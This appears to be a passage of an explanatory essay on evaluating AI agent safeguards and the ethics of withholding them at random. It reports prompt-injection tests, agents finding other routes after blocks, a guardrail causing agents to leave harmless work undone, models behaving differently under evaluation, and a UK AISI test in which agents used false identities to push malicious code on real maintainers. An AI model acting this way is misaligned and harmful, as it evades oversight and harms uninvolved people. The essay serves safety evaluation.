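Anthropic commissioned a comparison like this from the testing company Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read during a task, and tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without added safeguards, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

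The same test included a model from OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex has a similar safeguard called Auto-review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Auto-review stopped about 13 in every 100 attacks, far more than auto mode did, even though a larger share of attacks still succeeded with Auto-review than with auto mode. Both figures describe the versions available in July 2026, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

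Sandbox tests can also show what an agent does after a block. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent 7,200 times without blocking anything, and it broke the sandbox's safety policy in 34% of runs. They wanted to predict the effect of two gates, which are safeguards that refuse risky actions but let the agent try something else. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke the policy.

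| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by treating every block as final | 24% | 10% |
| Predicted by rerunning only the blocked cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Observed with the gate in place | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The first prediction was too optimistic because an agent may break the policy in another way after a refusal. The lenient gate prevented about 6 harmful runs in every 100, not the 10 it implied. The second prediction was much better. Zhao and colleagues had saved copies of the sandbox just before the risky steps, so they could restore each copy, refuse the action and see what the agent did next.

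Agents respond differently to a refusal. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 coding agents under security restrictions and found that some tried again, some looked for another route and some gave up. Under the strictest restrictions, the agents' task completion rates were 7 to 18 percentage points lower. A safeguard's effect on one agent may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the next model.

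A safeguard can also cause problems that its catch rate does not measure. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers compared a coding agent's behaviour in 300 runs with a guardrail to its behaviour without one. They judged that the guardrail improved safety in 129 runs. In 7 runs it introduced abnormal behaviour, and in 55 the agent left harmless work undone that it could have finished.

The main weakness of a sandbox is that it leaves out much of the outside world, including customers whose orders could disappear and colleagues who might notice a mistake in time. Zhao and colleagues counted a broken policy as harm, but in real use some violations would do no damage and others would be disastrous. Small differences in the setup can also change the results. In another of their tests, an agent broke the policy in 17.8% of runs when it started with a clean workspace, compared with 11.5% when it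 took over files from another agent. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and not necessarily better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

### Asking experts about blocked actions

Experts can examine the actions that a safeguard has blocked without letting any of them run, and this may not take long. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went to Auto-review, which blocked 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of those blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. At that rate, a few specialists could study every block from a small company's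 agents, including what happened next.

Experts should be good at recognising false alarms, especially if they can see the whole session. Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. An expert might make the same mistake, but could ask the user afterwards.

Experts find it harder to judge what would have happened if the action had run. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, the agent tried to stop about two thousand running processes and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An engineer could estimate that loss fairly well. In another, the agent tried to publish an internal report on a public website, and the harm would have depended on who found it before someone took it down. In the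 third, the agent needed only to read billing information but asked for full administrative control of an account, which might have led to a disaster or to no harm at all.

Experts can disagree about such cases, and even when they agree, they can be wrong. The reviewers in *AgentGuard* agreed closely, but they were looking at what agents had done, not predicting the effects of actions that never ran. An operator can check experts' predictions by running some of the blocked actions in a sandbox. If the experts expected damage in 50 cases and it occurred in only 20, their other estimates are probably too high. This check works better for deleted files than for a leaked report, because a sandbox contains nobody who might read the report.

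### Comparing people who chose different modes

Real sessions include the users and systems that a sandbox leaves out. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. By its grades, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

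These percentages are the share of flagged sessions that contained serious harm, not the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If they also flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, 24 would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look much safer. But if they flagged 3,000, perhaps because blocked actions make a session more likely to be flagged, 72 would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have had more harmful sessions than manual mode, despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

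People also chose which mode to use, since auto mode was not yet the default. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that people who adopt an AI tool may be more motivated than those who don't. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. If these users were more likely to choose auto mode, their vigilance might explain some of auto mode's good record.

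People probably also do different kinds of work in manual and auto mode. Anthropic advises people to review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow this advice will do their most dangerous work in manual mode, so mistakes there are more likely to count as serious. That would make manual approval look worse even if both modes were equally good at stopping mistakes. Making auto mode the default does not solve the problem, because the people in manual mode are now mostly those who deliberately chose it.

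In the August article, Anthropic reported that users started 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. With those users' agreement, the company could run its classifier on the records of finished sessions, find the actions it would have blocked and see what those actions did. This would show what happens after dangerous actions run in real work, without taking a safeguard away from anyone. But people who switch off protection may be reckless, or may be using a disposable machine with nothing important on it, so the results might not apply to everyone else. The company should also use only past sessions, because silently watching a live one while an agent destroys someone's work would be hard to defend.

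### Comparing two safeguards

Random assignment would remove the differences between users, and it raises fewer objections if everyone still has a safeguard. Clinical equipoise is easier to satisfy because informed people can reasonably disagree about which of two good safeguards is better. Nobody has to go without a protection that experts agree works, and bystanders keep some protection too.

If manual approval catches as few harmful actions in real use as it did in Anthropic's study, assigning people to it now instead of auto mode would leave them nearly unprotected.

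There was more room for doubt before August. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action by hand. The company could have given users the new default in random order, as the city could with its new cameras, and let everyone switch modes freely. Instead, it changed the default by subscription plan, and people on different plans probably do different work.

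A comparison between two versions of auto mode would be easier to justify. With the quick first check alone, the classifier missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous actions, compared with 17% with both checks, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4%. This stricter version might prevent more harm, or it might annoy people so much that they switch it off. Experts could reasonably disagree about this, and a randomized trial could settle it.

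The trial would still let some dangerous actions run, because the lenient version allows actions that the strict one blocks. It would amount to a pass-through limited to the actions on which the two versions disagree. People in the lenient group would face no more risk than auto mode users do today. The operator could estimate that risk in advance by running both versions on the same real actions, enforcing only the decisions of the version already in use, and asking experts to grade the disagreements.

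The trial would reveal very little about actions that both versions block, which probably include most of the worst ones.

### What only a pass-through would show

An operator can observe much of a safeguard's performance without letting any blocked action run. The operator can find harm from actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, because those actions ran. The operator can also track what happens after each block, including any damage the agent then does in another way.

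The remaining question is how much more harm would occur among people who use the safeguard if the actions it now blocks went ahead. That depends on whether users would step in, whether backups would work and whether the agent would have caused the same damage anyway. Sandboxes and expert judgement can provide estimates, and records of unprotected users can improve them. But only a pass-through, which chooses at random whether to block or release an action, can measure the difference directly for people who rely on the safeguard.

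No published study appears to have randomly let actions past an agent safeguard in live use, although a company could have run such a trial privately. The nearest equivalent is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who let every risky action run in a sandbox. They started from existing records partly because a live trial "exposes users to the risk under assessment".

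## Whether an agent safeguard may be withheld at random

A live trial of an agent safeguard puts other people at risk as well as the agent's users. In July 2026, agents in a British government test took actions against people who had no connection with the test. The test was not designed as a pass-through, but it is the closest public example of what can happen when agents act in the real world without some of their usual safeguards.

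### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models to measure how well agents could solve it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute switched off the developers' misuse filters and gave the agents internet access to find the limit of what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

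Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. They occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from a single run of an OpenAI model.

AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it acknowledged that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding and only human vigilance stopped them. The maintainer has a complaint even though the attempt failed, because he or she had not agreed to any of it and had to deal with a campaign of deception from a government research system.

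The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admitted it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Mistakes in the instructions also led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its limits, but agents broke the limits in other runs too. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring first picked up something unusual on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

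Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two outside experts on the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called it "good science and reasonable practice" but thought AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." The unrestricted internet access is also hard to reconcile with London's condition that every risk be necessary, since AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. Such controls would have made this test less realistic, because real attackers have the whole internet, but agents don't need to be able to message strangers in order to download tools.

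AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could now resume most of the work.

AISI was measuring what the models could do rather than what the filters prevented, and it did not compare these runs with similar ones that had the filters on. The runs were therefore not a holdout, and they don't show how many of the 19 actions the filters would have stopped. AISI also did not foresee that its agents would target outsiders, and it learned what they had done only afterwards. An operator running a pass-through, by contrast, releases actions that its own safeguard has just flagged as dangerous. This warning makes any harm harder to excuse, but it also gives the operator a chance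 to prevent it by inspecting each action and deciding whether it is safe enough to include.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) states that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A pass-through could come close to that standard only if it released nothing that could do lasting damage.

### The case for releasing some actions

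Suppose a company proposes to release one in 20 of the actions that its agent safeguard blocks, chosen at random, and to compare the outcomes with those after the other blocks. Its best argument is that nobody has measured how much harm such safeguards prevent in live use. Companies often count blocks instead. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its business customers, included at least one block by auto mode, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". This is the same mistake as counting a defibrillator's shocks, because many of those blocks may be false alarms.

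False alarms can also make people less safe. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether, and a classifier that interrupts too often could have the same effect. If a pass-through showed which blocks were unnecessary, the company could stop making them, and more people might leave the safeguard on.

The company could add that many users already go without protection. By Anthropic's figures for mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. About 48% of people using the command-line version had standing rules that allowed all or nearly all shell commands. Releasing one blocked action in 20 for a few thousand users would add very little risk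 by comparison.

These figures suggest that the company could find plenty of volunteers, but they do not justify experimenting on people who chose to keep the safeguard on. A user who turns it off may also endanger customers or colleagues who never agreed to the risk, and that user's choice does not give the company the right to endanger more of them.

The company could make better use of these volunteers, who normally work without checks, by asking them to let it switch the safeguard on in a random half of their sessions. This would measure the safeguard's effect in real work without taking it away from anyone, though the result might not apply to people who want protection. The objection that the company is acting like a lifeguard who rescues every second swimmer is weaker here because the volunteers had already declined the safeguard, but it still applies to strangers whom their agents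 might harm.

### The case against

The company that wants to release the actions also supplies the agent that proposes them. It therefore cannot claim that it has only stopped helping, any more than a factory can when it removes the guard from a running machine.

Users may also have given up another protection because they had this one, as auto mode's users gave up Claude Code's permission requests. If the company lets an action run without asking the user, neither the classifier nor the user can stop it. The user is then worse off than if auto mode had never existed, though probably not by much, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught few dangerous commands.

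Random release also helps attackers, who can keep trying. Suppose an attacker hides malicious instructions in web pages that agents are likely to read, and the safeguard would normally block every resulting action. If the company releases 5% of blocked actions, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Even if it releases only 1%, the chance is 63%. An agent that responds to a block by trying again has the same advantage. The company can deal with repeated attempts by drawing once per session, much as Manapat recommended for online checkouts, but an attacker may reach thousands of sessions. Anything that might be an attack should therefore always stay blocked. This would also make it safer for the company to tell the public about the experiment, because attackers would gain less from knowing.

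The other objections are that bystanders cannot consent and that some actions cannot be undone. How serious these objections are depends on what the agent is trying to do, so a single verdict on the whole safeguard would be too strict for some actions or too lenient for others.

### Who could be in equipoise, and about which actions

Under Freedman's rule, the relevant experts would be independent security specialists and the engineers who run the kind of system the agent is working on, once both groups had studied a sample of blocked actions. Users who find the blocks annoying can describe how false alarms affect them, but this does not make them experts on what the blocks prevent.

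These experts could easily disagree about one kind of action and all agree about another. Suppose again that each block wastes $2 of somebody's time. Dividing that $2 by the average cost of a harm gives the share of blocks that must prevent harm for blocking to be worthwhile. The costs in the table are invented.

| Blocked action | Average cost if it does harm | Share of blocks that must prevent harm |
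|---|---|---|
| Deleting temporary files | $20 | 10% |
| Emailing a stranger | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| Changing a live customer database | $50,000 | 0.004% |

Now suppose that, for each kind of action, the experts' estimates of the share of blocks that prevent harm range from 1% to 30%. Some experts would block the deletion of temporary files and others would allow it, so there could be equipoise. None would allow the database changes, because even the most sceptical expert's estimate is 250 times what is needed to justify blocking them. They would all block the emails too, but this result is less secure, because the most sceptical expert would allow them if the average harm from an email were less than $200.

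Even equipoise about the total would not be enough if the user got the benefit and a stranger bore the risk.

### Temporary files in a test environment

In this case, a developer has agreed to take part in the experiment. The agent tries to delete temporary files in a test environment with no live data, and the safeguard blocks it. Anthropic grades the severity of agents' actions from 0 to 10, with 0 for fully reversible actions confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.

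The company may release a random share of these actions because the developer has consented, nobody else is exposed, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether blocking does more good than harm. If a deletion were a mistake, the developer would lose some time but nothing that London would call a basic interest. A sandbox test could show only which files disappear, not whether the developer wanted them or would have stepped in to save them. Releasing about 384 deletions (3.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05²) would let the company estimate, to within five percentage points, what share of them remove something the developer wanted, whatever the true share is.

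The permission depends on the files actually being temporary and the environment being a test. A folder named "temp" may contain the only copy of a week's work, and a test environment may hold a password that also opens a live system. The company should check what each command would affect, without relying on the agent's description, and keep the block in place if it cannot tell. It should also copy the files before letting the command run, and keep the copy long enough for the developer to notice anything missing.

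The approval should lapse when the company gives the agent a new model. AISI's experience suggests that a risk acceptable with one model may not be acceptable with a more capable one, even if the task and environment are the same.

### An email to a stranger

Suppose an agent working for a sales manager tries to email someone who has never dealt with the company, and the safeguard blocks the message. Unlike the manager, the recipient has not joined the experiment, and nobody can unsend an email. The message might be a polite enquiry that takes ten seconds of the recipient's time, or it could contain a customer's private details or a false claim that leads the recipient to send money. In the British test, an agent sent real people messages designed to make them run malicious code.

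The company should not release these emails at random without reading them. Even if experts were unsure whether blocking the average message does more harm than good, their uncertainty would not justify sending someone the worst one, and the manager cannot consent on that person's behalf.

A limited version would be acceptable. With the manager's permission, someone independent could read the blocked messages and pick out those that the manager could properly have sent. The company could then send a random half of these and hold back the rest. The recipients would get only ordinary business correspondence, and the company would learn how much its false alarms reduce replies and delay work.

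This would not measure the harm that blocking prevents, because the harmful messages would never go out. The company could send some of them to volunteers who had agreed to receive deceptive emails, after replacing any links or attachments with harmless ones. But volunteers who expect to be deceived are likely to be more careful than strangers, so the estimate of harm would probably be too low.

### A change to a live customer database

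In the last case, the safeguard blocks an attempt by an online shop's agent to change customer records. Anthropic rates deleting rows from a live database as severity 7 and recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

The company should not release any of these changes at random, however small the percentage. The shop's owner can accept a risk to the shop's income but not a risk to its customers, who may lose an order they urgently need or have their address exposed. Experts could hardly be in equipoise, because a block is worthwhile even if it prevents only a little harm. The Helsinki rule covers medical research, but its ban on adding a risk of serious or irreversible harm also seems right here.

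A backup does not make the experiment safe. If the shop copies its database every night and an agent damages it at noon, restoring the copy loses the morning's orders. Restoring it also cannot bring back a parcel that went to the wrong address or personal details that someone has already downloaded.

Blocking can do serious damage too, for example if the agent was trying to fix a fault that was charging customers twice. That is a good reason to decide quickly, but the engineer responsible for the database can make the decision, so there is no need to leave it to chance. The engineer should do better than Anthropic's testers did, because he or she would see a single flagged change and the reason for the flag, rather than a long series of requests.

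Refusing the experiment means nobody will have a randomized estimate of how much harm the safeguard prevents in live databases, where it may matter most. Results from temporary files would be a poor substitute. But the company can run every blocked change on a copy of the database and count the damaged records. It would still have to estimate how the damage would affect customers, which is a much smaller unknown than what the change would have done.

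### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing AI systems on people in real-world conditions. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, which reproduces the law, a developer may run such a test only if it meets a list of conditions, including these:

- The national authority responsible has approved the plan. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, this counts as approval unless national law says otherwise.
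- The test lasts no longer than necessary and no more than six months. The developer can extend it by another six months after notifying the authority and explaining why.
- Participants have given informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- Suitably qualified people oversee the test.
- People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

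After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test, and is liable under ordinary law for any damage it causes. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not have any negative effect on the participants.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* lists what participants must know before they agree. This includes the purpose of the test, how long they will take part, their right to refuse and how they can ask for a decision to be reversed. The developer must also tell them about any "possible inconvenience". This is a weak requirement compared with the American rule that researchers must describe foreseeable risks, and few people would describe the loss of their files as an inconvenience.

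The consent rule does not protect bystanders, because it applies only to people who participate in the test. The reversibility condition could protect them, since it is not limited to effects on participants. But its wording suits decisions an employer can withdraw, such as rejecting a job application, better than it suits an agent's actions. Among the three cases, a developer could meet these conditions for the temporary files if it kept copies. It could not meet the reversibility condition for the email, even if the sender had consented, or for many of the database changes.

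Article 60 probably would not apply to a pass-through on an ordinary coding agent. It covers only tests of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for identifying people by their faces or controlling borders, and only before those systems go on the market. A company that withheld a safeguard from an agent already on sale would be outside these rules, though other laws, such as data protection and liability law, could still apply.

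The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the testing rules in July 2026. Article 60 had covered only a list of high-risk uses, and it now also covers high-risk AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each country allow real-world tests of AI in another group of products, including machinery. A country that does so must keep the rules on consent, withdrawal and the six-month limit, but need not keep the reversibility condition. Perhaps lawmakers thought the condition made little sense for machinery, because a movement that has injured someone cannot be undone. If so, they dropped it in the cases where harm is most likely to be permanent. The regulation still requires a high level of protection for health and safety, so a country could put the condition back in its own rules.

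The extended rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The same regulation postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
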